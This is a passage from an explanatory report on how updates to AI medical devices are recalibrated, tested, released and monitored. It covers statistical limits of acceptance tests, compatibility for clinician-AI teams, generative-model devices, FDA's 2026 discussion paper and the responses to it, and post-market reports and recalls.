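Changing *a* raises or lowers every patient's risk estimate, and changing *b* spreads the estimates out or draws them together. After each outcome, the method updates *a* and *b* by Bayes' theorem, which combines the evidence from earlier data with the new outcome. A cautious starting assumption keeps a few unusual patients from changing the correction much.

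The simpler version, Bayesian logistic revision (BLR), treats the ideal correction as constant. A second version, MarBLR, expects it to change from time to time. Both come with a guarantee that makes no assumption about how fast conditions change: over the whole period, the average loss will exceed that of the unchanged model by no more than a limit the maker can set in advance. For BLR, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

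(*d* / *T*) × log(1 + *T* / *d*),

where *T* is the number of patients and *d* the number of values to learn, here two. Going from 100 patients to 10,000 reduces this expression from 0.079 to 0.0017. MarBLR can follow changes better, but its limit includes an extra term that does not shrink to zero.

The COPD study covered 108,002 admissions, of which 2,756 led to a diagnosis. The researchers trained the first model on 2,500 admissions and set the limit at 5% of its initial loss. They measured calibration with an index that is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model:

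| Method | Calibration index | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 1.526 | 0.904 |
| BLR recalibration | 0.693 | 0.906 |
| MarBLR recalibration | 0.450 | 0.907 |
| Regular retraining alone | 0.657 | 0.924 |
| Original and retrained models combined by BLR | 0.429 | 0.924 |

Recalibration corrected the size of the predicted risks but hardly changed how well the model ranked patients. Only retraining improved the ranking. Combining the two models kept that gain, improved calibration and retained the guarantee, which retraining alone does not provide.

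The guarantee covers the average over time, not every month or every group of patients. In a simulation where the retrained model suddenly deteriorated, the combined predictions also got worse before they recovered. In another simulation, applying the same correction to all patients left the calibration index at 0.590 for a group that made up 20% of patients, compared with 0.176 for the rest.

The two approaches make opposite demands on the maker:

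| | Learning to approve | Bayesian recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Must stay within a limit set in advance | No limit, though BLR adapts less well if the ideal correction keeps changing |
| Supply of outcomes | A random sample of current patients in every round | The outcome of each patient or small batch before the next correction |
| Average loss stays close to or below | The cost of abstaining | The loss of the original model |

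Recalibrating after every outcome also merges the test, the decision and the release into one step. No candidate version waits for approval, so a regulator would have to accept the procedure as an automatic modification.

Both methods need outcomes that the software has not distorted. Feng and colleagues suggest waiting before using an outcome, so that doctors have time to correct missed diagnoses, but the records will still lack the cases that treatment prevented. In the sepsis example, 80 of the 160 flagged patients were in danger, but the records show only 40 cases. Recalibration would therefore lower their average predicted risk from 50% to 25%. The new figure would fit the records better and satisfy the guarantee, but doctors who trusted it might stop giving the treatment that had prevented the other cases.

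## What can a version that passes every check still get wrong?

A candidate version can pass every check and still be worse for some of the people who depend on it, even if the patients stay the same, every recorded diagnosis is correct and the developers have never seen the test cases. For example, the wrist-fracture candidate that missed scaphoid fractures met every criterion in its protocol.

### Small groups of patients

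The test set of 2,000 X-rays contains 400 fractures. If 20 of them are in the scaphoid, the results might look like this:

| | Scaphoid fractures found, of 20 | Other fractures found, of 380 | All fractures found, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 18 (90%) | 350 (92%) | 368 (92%) |
| Candidate version | 10 (50%) | 358 (94%) | 368 (92%) |

A few extra fractures elsewhere hide the loss completely. The maker could add a criterion for each bone, but 20 cases give only a rough estimate. The usual formula for a 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is no help here. For 18 of 20 it runs from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval is better suited to small counts and cannot go above 100%:

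(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Fractures found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

Suppose the protocol covers ten kinds of fracture with 20 cases each, and a new version must find at least 16 of every 20. A version that truly finds 90% of every kind would still fail at least one of the ten criteria 36% of the time, so the rule would block many good updates. It would also let through some bad ones, because a version that finds only 70% of scaphoid fractures would pass the scaphoid criterion 24% of the time.

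Testing both versions on the same X-rays makes a difference easier to detect when there are few cases. If the candidate missed eight scaphoid fractures that the released version found, and found none that the released version missed, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.008. That p-value is valid only if the maker chose to examine scaphoid fractures before seeing the results. A reviewer who looks through dozens of groups will find some that got worse by chance, so a pattern noticed afterwards needs checking on new cases. Some groups are too small even for a paired test, such as the eight people with IPF for whom Fibresolve fell back on its old model.

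### Failures too rare to appear

If a program fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

A version can therefore pass 300 test cases without a failure and still have a failure rate of about 1%. If the 40 hospitals take 200,000 wrist X-rays a year, that could mean 2,000 failures a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

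The checks can easily miss a new fault. If the candidate misreads one X-ray in 2,000 because of something such as an unusual metal implant, a test set of 2,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no such X-ray. If it does contain one, the extra error will hardly change the score.

The score also counts all missed fractures equally, whether the patient has a hairline crack or a displaced fracture pressing on a nerve. A maker can collect a test set of severe cases and reject any candidate that misses one. Software can easily apply that rule, but a candidate that finds all 50 severe fractures in a test set could still miss almost 6% of severe fractures in general.

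### The same accuracy with different errors

Two versions that are each right about 900 of 1,000 patients have the same accuracy. The 100 patients each version gets wrong could be the same people or entirely different ones.

Doctors may care a great deal about the difference, because they learn where a program is unreliable. Suppose the fracture program struggles with wrists in plaster casts. The doctors know this, so they check those X-rays themselves, always correctly, and trust the program on the rest. Then the maker releases an update:

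| | Errors on 200 X-rays with a cast | Errors on 800 X-rays without | Program's accuracy | Errors the doctors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| New version | 10 | 50 | 94% | 50 |

The program has improved, but the doctors and the program together now do worse, at least until the doctors notice.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes a game in which a more accurate version of an AI sometimes lowered the scores of the teams using it. Online workers labelled objects with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was initially right 80% of the time. They could accept its advice or pay a cost to get the correct answer. They could score higher only by learning when to trust Marvin. Partway through, the researchers introduced the more accurate version. Team scores rose when the update kept Marvin's errors where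 workers expected them, but fell when it introduced errors in new places.

The workers adapted, and their performance settled again after the disruption. The game was also simpler than a hospital. People could learn the pattern in Marvin's errors in minutes, but a doctor may see a particular kind of error twice a year. The disruption could therefore be smaller in medicine, because doctors never learn the pattern, or last longer, because they take years to unlearn it.

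A maker can measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Version 1 of Fibresolve was right about 222 patients, and version 2 was also right about 220 of them, or 99%. This measure can be misleading. Suppose two versions are each right about 900 of 1,000 patients and never fail on the same patient. Compatibility is then 89% (800 of 900), even though the old version was right about all 100 patients the new one gets wrong. A clearer report would give the number of patients whom only the old version got right and let a clinician review their cases.

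Many clinical programs produce a risk score instead of a yes or no. For these, Otles and colleagues (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, proposed a measure based on pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. It is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. Two good models must agree on many pairs, so the measure has a minimum, which depends on their ROC-AUCs (*A*):

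minimum compatibility = (*A*old + *A*new − 1) / *A*old

With two models at 0.80, the minimum compatibility is 0.75. Developers have some choice above that minimum. Otles and colleagues added a penalty for incompatible rankings to the training procedure and found models that ranked patients just as well but were significantly more compatible with the old model.

This formula is based only on ranking. By this measure, the corrupted version from round 10 of the AEGIS sepsis experiment had a compatibility of at least 0.90 with the first version, although it missed more than half of the sepsis cases. A maker would also need to check compatibility at the threshold the hospital uses.

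Compatibility can reduce accuracy, since a model that must preserve old answers has less freedom to improve. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes an attempt to ease this trade-off by training the update to suit each user. In one experiment, with census categories standing in for users, the average gain was 12.7%, but it ranged from 3.9% for one category to 60.5% for another. For a medical device, this approach would require a different version for each doctor, and the maker would need enough cases to test each one.

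### From a better score to better care

Accuracy is agreement with the reference standard. Safety depends on the harm that results from using the software, and efficacy depends on whether patients do better with it than without it. A more accurate version helps a patient only if a clinician sees its output in time and makes a better decision because of it.

Version 2 of Fibresolve, for example, flagged three more people with IPF. One hope for such software is that fewer patients will need a lung biopsy, but nearly everyone in the test set had already had one, so the test could not show whether the update would have spared anyone the operation. It might have prevented three biopsies if the specialists were unsure and trusted the software, but none if they would have diagnosed those three patients from the scan anyway.

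A better score can even lead to worse care. In the sepsis experiment, the version from round 9 found 310 patients with sepsis, against 272 for the first version, but raised more than twice as many false alarms. If similar software could warn staff in time, and they acted on 90% of the first version's warnings, they would treat 245 patients with sepsis. After the update, they would have to act on at least 79% of the warnings to treat as many. If the extra false alarms reduced the response to 75%, they would treat only 232.

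Rerunning stored cases can't show how often clinicians respond to warnings, because no clinician is treating those patients during the rerun. The maker has to observe clinicians using the new version. To measure the effect on patients, it also needs a comparison group, ideally chosen at random. Such a study would be excessive for every small update, but it is more reasonable when an update changes how often the software interrupts staff, what it shows them or how strongly it recommends an action.

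### Faults that automatic tests catch well

Software is much better at finding ordinary programming faults, because the correct result is known exactly and nobody has to make a diagnosis. A script can run thousands of such tests before each release:

- It can feed the program damaged files, empty fields and images of the wrong body part, and confirm that the program reports an error instead of a diagnosis.
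- It can enter the same blood test in different units and confirm that the risk score stays the same.
- It can remove a patient's lung capacity and confirm that Fibresolve switches to its old model.
- It can process a day's worth of scans at once and look for crashes, delays and results attached to the wrong patient.

A change of units should have its own test because a simple range check may miss it. A blood glucose of 30 is dangerously high in millimoles per litre and dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre. Both can occur in a real patient, so the program has to read the unit as well as the number.

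These tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of, and they run on the maker's computers. A hospital's records system could still mislabel units and send the program bad data. Within those limits, the tests take few resources to run, are repeatable, and give results that need little interpretation.

### Devices that write free text

Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. Many medical uses rely on a *large language model* (LLM), which writes text in response to text. One device might summarise a consultation, and another might talk to a patient about chest pain.

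Two doctors would summarise the same consultation in different words and with different details, and both be right, so a script cannot simply compare the device's summary with a stored one. A fluent summary can also contain a serious error. The Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of a false diagnosis that the doctor and patient never discussed but the device adds to the summary.

One solution is to replace the single right answer with a list of requirements. For example, the summary must mention the penicillin allergy, give the correct dose and not add a diagnosis. Clinicians have to write a list for every test case, and an unexpected error can still get through.

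The standard a device should be compared against is also unsettled. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA is considering either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or a "median clinician in practice". The same device could pass one comparison and fail the other, since the median clinician makes mistakes that a panel would catch. Digital Health Insights questions how the median-clinician standard would fit with legal liability for harm or satisfy patients worried about safety.

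A device's answers to the same question can also vary from one run to the next. If it gives dangerous advice in 1% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 99% of the time. About 300 runs would give a 95% chance of catching it, but they would cover only one patient's question. A thorough test needs many patients, several phrasings of each question, and repeated runs of each phrasing.

A maker can reduce the problem by limiting what the language model decides. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, says that in a device from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025, the model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. The maker of such a device can test the protocol against exact answers, like any other software, and focus the harder tests on whether the model passes information to and from the protocol correctly.

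### When the supplier changes the model

Many makers build their devices on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and often runs on its own servers. If the supplier updates that model, the device may behave differently. The maker has not produced a candidate version, so a check that starts when the maker retrains would never run. The new behaviour reaches patients without the maker testing it or deciding to release it.

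The manufacturer also knows little about what changed, because suppliers often limit information about a model's design and training data. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports FDA's position that the manufacturer must still evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model. FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to a supplier's updates.

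The simplest protection is a contract that lets the maker stay on one exact version of the model and requires notice before the supplier withdraws it. The maker can then treat the replacement as a candidate version and test it before release.

Innolitics also proposes running a fixed set of tests every night to catch a supplier that changes the model without notice. This would detect a large change within a day, though some patients would already have used the changed device. The alarm threshold also needs to be set carefully, because a 5% false-alarm rate per night would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Because the test repeats the same questions, even years of good results are little evidence of how the model would answer other questions.

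### Letting software grade the text

Reading thousands of summaries takes clinicians a long time, so a maker may want another language model to grade them. FDA's paper leaves this option open. Innolitics says FDA's expectation that graders be independent of the maker and the model's developer would also apply to an LLM grader. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing system, suggests having clinicians grade 1,000 reports by hand and an LLM trained on their judgments grade the other 9,000. In a 2024 proposal to FDA, the company had engineers and radiologists audit the grader, with a target acceptance rate above 95%.

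A high rate of agreement can be misleading when serious errors are rare. Suppose clinicians and an automatic grader both read 1,000 summaries:

| | Clinicians find a serious error | Clinicians find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the summary | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Grader passes the summary | 20 | 960 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with the clinicians on 970 summaries, or 97%, but misses two thirds of the serious errors. A grader that passed everything would also reach 97%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

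κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98, or 0.951, so kappa is 0.39. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the grader that passes everything would score 0. The grader's sensitivity to serious errors is even more useful, but with only 30 errors, the 95% interval for that sensitivity runs from 19% to 51%.

This matters most when the maker compares two versions. If the next version makes 40 serious but subtler errors, the grader might catch only five. With the same ten false flags, it would report 15 bad summaries instead of 20, and an automatic check would record an improvement. The maker therefore needs to compare the grader with clinicians again whenever the model changes substantially, even if the grader worked well on the old version's errors. The risk is probably greater if the grader and the device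 use the same foundation model, since they may make the same mistakes.

### What FDA asked in August 2026

FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy. It leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

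The paper compares testing a device to training and licensing a doctor. The maker would first run standard tests of knowledge and safety, then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, it could run the device on old records, run it alongside normal care without showing anyone its output, or conduct a prospective study. Of these, only a prospective study could show whether the device changes what clinicians do.

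The most important question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three things this monitoring could include: repeating the original tests against thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations or outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

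Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options for updates, from documentation in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before use. A PCCP is one option for changes the maker can anticipate, so it fits a planned retraining better than a supplier's update, whose content the maker may not know until it arrives.

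FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a foundation model's developer would describe the model and promise to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency may rely heavily on the companies to keep it informed.

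### The responses

FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, describes as offering competing advice.

Innolitics strongly supports trading some testing before sale for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Both points are true, but monitoring finds failures only after patients have encountered them, and it can be slow. If clinicians review 100 outputs a month, they need 30 months without a serious error to show that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000. If the supplier changes the model during that time, the count must restart because the earlier outputs came from a different model.

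Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will accept the trade, because the agency allowed for something similar in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to use it. She also points out that the paper does not discuss how makers should define what a device with varied outputs must do. Without that definition, makers cannot derive acceptance criteria, and an automatic check has no rule to apply.

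The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to the comparison with doctors. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, instead of claims about general "competency". Task-specific tests would also suit updates better, because it is easier for a maker to set a limit on how many emergencies a new version may miss than on how much competence it may lose.

According to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), the telemedicine lobbying group ATA Action supports PCCPs and wants FDA to compare a device with the care patients would really get without it, which in some rural areas means months of waiting or no care at all. This comparison is sensible when a device first goes on sale, but the realistic alternative to an update is the version patients already have. A new version could be far better than no care and still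 be worse than the one it replaces.

The other responses differ mainly over who should do the work. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want makers to be accountable for safety and performance because they see makers as best equipped to evaluate their own tools. MedTech Dive reported that the device industry group AdvaMed, responding to an earlier FDA request about AI devices in general, opposed new universal monitoring rules and argued that existing quality requirements were enough. Covington says formal policy on generative devices could take months or years. It notes that FDA authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law, so individual clearances may again set the practice before any guidance does.

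## What oversight does an automatic check still need?

Under a PCCP, the maker is mainly responsible for noticing when a new version reaches patients with a fault that its test missed. The maker also trained the version, chose the test cases, wrote the acceptance criteria and earns money from the update. FDA reviews the plan once and does not intend to re-review changes made under it, even when a later submission describes them. Patients may therefore get a version before anyone outside the company has seen its test results.

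### The maker as its own examiner

A conflict of interest can distort a test without anyone lying. Suppose a candidate version of the wrist-fracture program finds 358 of the 400 fractures in the test set, or 89.5%, when the protocol requires 90%. An engineer looks through the 42 misses, decides that five of the X-rays are too blurry to judge, and removes them. The score is now 358 of 395, or 90.6%, and the version passes. But the engineer had no reason to look for blurry X-rays among the 358 correct answers, and perhaps 45 of those were equally blurry. With all 50 blurry X-rays removed, the score would be 313 of 350, or 89.4%, and the version would fail.

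FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for excluding poor-quality cases, and a fixed criterion would have prevented this error. Other safeguards address other failures:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed before anyone sees results | Adjusting the test to rescue a version | A bad rule stays until FDA authorises a new one |
| Outside tester | Easy test cases and biased judgement calls | Fees, delay and a separate set of diagnosed cases |
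| Human sign-off | Faults that no rule covers | Specialists' time, and decisions that vary between reviewers |
| Audit records | Hidden retests and exclusions | Staff to keep the records and somebody independent to read them |
| Public notice of each version | Users who don't know that the software has changed | Work for the maker, and more notices than users will read |

Fixed rules require the least extra work, and a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) already includes them. They can still be lenient, because the maker drafts them and FDA has to judge them before any candidate update exists.

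A city health centre in Moscow ran its own tests of a commercial program that looks for breast cancer, as described in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025). The centre held the test cases and set the pass marks. A radiologist first tried the program on four examinations, to avoid wasting effort on unfinished software. The program then needed a ROC-AUC of at least 0.81 on 100 examinations, a level based on how well radiologists do. Once the program was running at 112 clinics and hospitals, the centre counted technical defects, such as missing answers, every month and advised the vendor to update the program if defects exceeded 10%. An expert also scored a random sample of the program's answers. Over successive updates, ROC-AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 and the average share of technical defects fell from 9% to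 1%.

The process lasted two years and nine months before the program joined the compulsory health insurance system. For the first ten months of monitoring, the centre had the resources to review only 20 examinations a month, and later 80. The vendor could also repeat the accuracy test on the same 100 examinations after an update, so part of the gain may be luck. The evaluation was not fully independent, since two of the paper's nine authors worked for the vendor.

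Human sign-off can catch a pattern like the missed scaphoid fractures, but only if reviewers have time to look. If the maker tuned a separate version for each of its 40 hospitals every month, reviewers would receive 480 test reports a year. Spending two hours on each would take 960 hours, about half of one specialist's working year, while a sign-off after five minutes would add very little. Reviewers employed by the maker also share its interest in the update passing.

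American quality rules require manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release. The most useful records are those of failed attempts, because a version that passed on its sixth try deserves less confidence than one that passed on its first. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software for examining tissue samples, recommends documenting version control, responsible approval, an audit trail and a rollback plan for every update.

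### The case for less human review

Hospitals must keep using the old version while an update is under review. Suppose the 40 hospitals see 40,000 wrist fractures a year, and a good update raises sensitivity by 2 percentage points. Each month of delay then leads to about 67 missed fractures that the new version would have found. If a maker proposes ten updates, nine of them good, and reviewers spend a month on each, the delays lead to about 600 missed fractures.

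The tenth update is 2 points worse than the version it would replace, and the reviewers stop it. This prevents 800 missed fractures if the update would otherwise have stayed in use for a year, which makes the reviews worthwhile, but only 200 if monitoring would have exposed the problem within three months. The case for human review before release is therefore weaker when monitoring is fast. It is stronger when updates bring only small gains, since delaying them does little harm, or when a bad version could miss the most dangerous fractures.

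Software is also more consistent than human reviewers. It applies the same rule to every candidate update, while two panels may disagree, or one panel may relax its standards as a launch date approaches.

*Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* (Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trade-off in regulation as a whole. Weak rules let careless makers harm patients, and the public then pushes for strict ones. Strict or badly run rules can keep useful products from patients, which creates pressure to loosen them. The paper's main example is the EU's 2017 device regulation, which raised requirements when there were too few notified bodies to assess products. Some companies reportedly began seeking American approval first. A maker could create the same bottleneck by requiring specialists to approve every update but hiring too few specialists.

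One compromise is an expert review every couple of years, as Feng and colleagues suggested in 2019, with automatic decisions in between. A maker could also set the level of review according to the change. Software alone might decide on retraining with more data of the same kind, while specialists examine updates with new model designs, new thresholds or scores close to the limit.

### Releasing a version gradually

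The amount of review needed beforehand also depends on how many patients a bad version could reach before someone stops it. A cautious release of the wrist-fracture program might go like this:

1. The maker installs the candidate beside the released version. Both read the same new X-rays, but doctors see only the released version's answers.
2. If the candidate does well, the maker switches it on at a few hospitals with different X-ray machines and patients.
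3. Staff compare its results with warning and stop limits that the maker set before the release.
4. The maker extends the release to more hospitals, pauses it to investigate, or returns the first hospitals to the old version.

*Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) calls the first step a silent trial and says it can also test how the software fits into a hospital's work and help staff choose risk thresholds. The trial runs the candidate on images from today's scanners and patients, which a stored test set may not represent. Comparing the versions can also take fairly little specialist time. If the 40 hospitals take 200,000 wrist X-rays a year, or about 3,850 a week, and the versions disagree on 5% of them, specialists need to read only about 190 from a week's X-rays to see which version is right more often.

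A silent trial can't show how doctors will react to the new version. For a sepsis tool, comparing it with the released version may also be unfair, because the released version's warnings still prevent some cases. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review of such trials found huge variation in methods and measures, and a lack of clear guidelines. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends using this stage to look for bias between groups of patients, and testing the software on difficult inputs, such as images badly distorted by metal implants, before doctors rely on it.

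Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, follows a similar sequence for radiology software it develops itself. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a limited rollout to check that the program receives the right scans and processes them in time. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their normal work. If it appears safe and useful, Mayo releases it fully, typically starting at one site.

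Monitoring a few sites for the first few weeks catches crashes much better than it catches lost accuracy. Two of the 40 hospitals would see about 38 wrist fractures a week. If sensitivity fell from 92% to 84%, the expected number of misses would rise from three to six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The engineer who monitored two hospitals for a week before updating the rest would probably have noticed a program that froze, but not one that had become twice as likely to miss a fracture.

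### What monitoring can catch

Monitoring the software's accuracy requires correct answers to compare its results with. While radiologists still read every image, their disagreements with the software provide some of these answers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this source disappears if software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists check a random selection. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often depend on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

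A simple count of how often a program runs can reveal a failure. Mayo had 17 programs in use, and staff discovered that two had stopped receiving scans when their weekly run counts fell to zero. One traces nerve pathways in the brain on MRI. Somebody had changed the description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. The other outlines the prostate for radiation therapy, and a change to the hospital's computer systems had stopped scans from reaching it. Staff repaired the routing for the first program and retired the second, since another model was already available for the same job.

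Neither model had changed. As with a supplier's update, a check triggered by retraining would not have run, and retraining would not have helped. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the precise cause of a decline before changing a model, and afterwards repeating all the tests done before its first release.

### When going back is not enough

Rolling back protects future patients, but it doesn't help someone already sent home with a broken scaphoid partly because the faulty version missed it. To find such patients, the hospital needs to know which version read each X-ray. The maker can then run the stored X-rays through a better version, and doctors can call back patients whose results change. This could work for a fracture found within days, but a patient with untreated sepsis may not survive that long.

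Going back to the old version may no longer be safe. The maker may have replaced it because it had begun to fail, as an alarm like the one in AEGIS would indicate. It may have a security flaw, or depend on a language model that the supplier has withdrawn. The hospital's equipment may also have changed since. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested breast cancer models on ultrasound images made before and after an update to the imaging software. Two models did better on the new images and one did worse. A hospital that goes back to an old version after such a change may be using a combination that nobody has tested.

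The maker can reduce this risk by running the old version silently for a while after the release to check whether it still works. If neither version is safe, the hospital has to switch the software off and let doctors work without it. This is realistic only if the hospital still has enough trained staff to do the work.

### What FDA asks about updates

The guidance on PCCPs covers most of these steps, largely through questions that the maker should consider when writing its plan:

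- **Installation:** How will the maker decide when to update? Will it verify that safety features such as alarms still work afterwards?
- **Notice to users:** How will users learn about changes in performance and known problems? Will they see which version produced an answer? Can they read the new label before installing the update, or decline it?
- **Monitoring:** How will the maker track harm for each version, and find declines in particular groups of patients? How will it count misdiagnoses that don't qualify as reportable harm?
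- **Correction:** Are there criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version? If the maker can rerun old patient data, will it do so, and tell patients about changes that matter clinically?

FDA recommends that the label describe the changes and the data behind them. The label should leave out changes that have not yet reached the user, because they could cause confusion. Monitoring may need to differ between automatic and manual updates.

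These questions make it harder for a maker to overlook a problem, but they don't specify what the answers should be. FDA asks about rollback only "if applicable". Letting hospitals decline an update protects those that distrust the new version, but the maker then has to monitor several versions at once, and some patients stay on a weaker one.

### Reports of harm after release

If monitoring fails, the remaining safeguard is a report to FDA. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that may involve their device, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the entries for AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices.

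A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app accounted for most of the reports, with 319 and 275 respectively. In Babic and colleagues' breakdown by product type, the four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%. This does not support their statement that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI.

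The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. The database does not record how often people use each device, and a careful maker may report more. Many of the glucose meter's reports involved user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The categories can mislead too. Two of the 943 reports concerned deaths, but according to their text, the device caused neither. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later developed serious chest pain. The maker, HeartFlow, reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software. The reports also lacked basic details. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices overall.

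Gradual decline does not appear in the database because reports describe single events. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that puts a patient's risk of a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program has not necessarily malfunctioned, since an 80% risk leaves a 20% chance of that. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but a doctor treating one of them cannot see this. If the wrist-fracture program's sensitivity fell from 92% to 88%, it would miss 12 of every 100 fractures instead of eight, and each extra miss would look like the ones doctors already knew about. Doctors who find a program useless may also ignore it without filing a report.

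Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell FDA every three months about significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. This proposal would suit a device with a PCCP, because its maker should already be collecting much of the information. It would still depend on the maker's honesty, and Babic and colleagues found very little oversight of makers' reporting.

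Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA can also order a maker to collect and analyse data on a device after it goes on sale. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) recommends closer inspection of devices whose outputs give objective grounds for concern. It cites former FDA commissioner Robert Califf, who said the agency cannot by itself oversee AI after release.

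### What recalls add

A recall shows that a maker or regulator considered a problem serious enough to act on. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

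*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a recall rate of 5.8% for AI devices, lower than the rate for 510(k) devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their faults may be harder to notice, and recall rates alone are not enough to tell which.

Devices from publicly traded companies had almost six times the odds of a recall in Lee and colleagues' analysis, which adjusted for whether the device had clinical validation. They suggest that investors may push companies to launch sooner. That would fit the worry about makers testing their own updates, but the analysis did not adjust for sales, and more people use a popular device and could notice a fault. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between recalls and missing information about clinical studies,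 and their estimate was also compatible with no link.

Recall data are even less informative about updates. Lee and colleagues sorted recalls into five causes and gave numbers for four, including 109 for errors in diagnosis or measurement. The remaining two recalls would belong to the fifth, changes after the device went on sale. But an update that made a device measure wrongly could easily be counted among the 109. The study also left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so a maker could release a bad version and correct it with another update without being counted.

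Some recalls also happened without an earlier report of harm. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching problem report in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Somebody must have found those problems another way, perhaps through the maker's own monitoring.

### The regulator's part in monitoring

The weakness of these reports matters because Gilbert and colleagues supported change protocols in 2021 on condition that the regulator stayed closely involved in monitoring. They wanted continuous data from real patients because manufacturers' usual follow-up studies take months or years after a change to gather enough patients, which is too slow for software that changes often. They also criticised the EU's draft AI Act for implying such protocols without explaining what they must contain, and called for detailed guidance.

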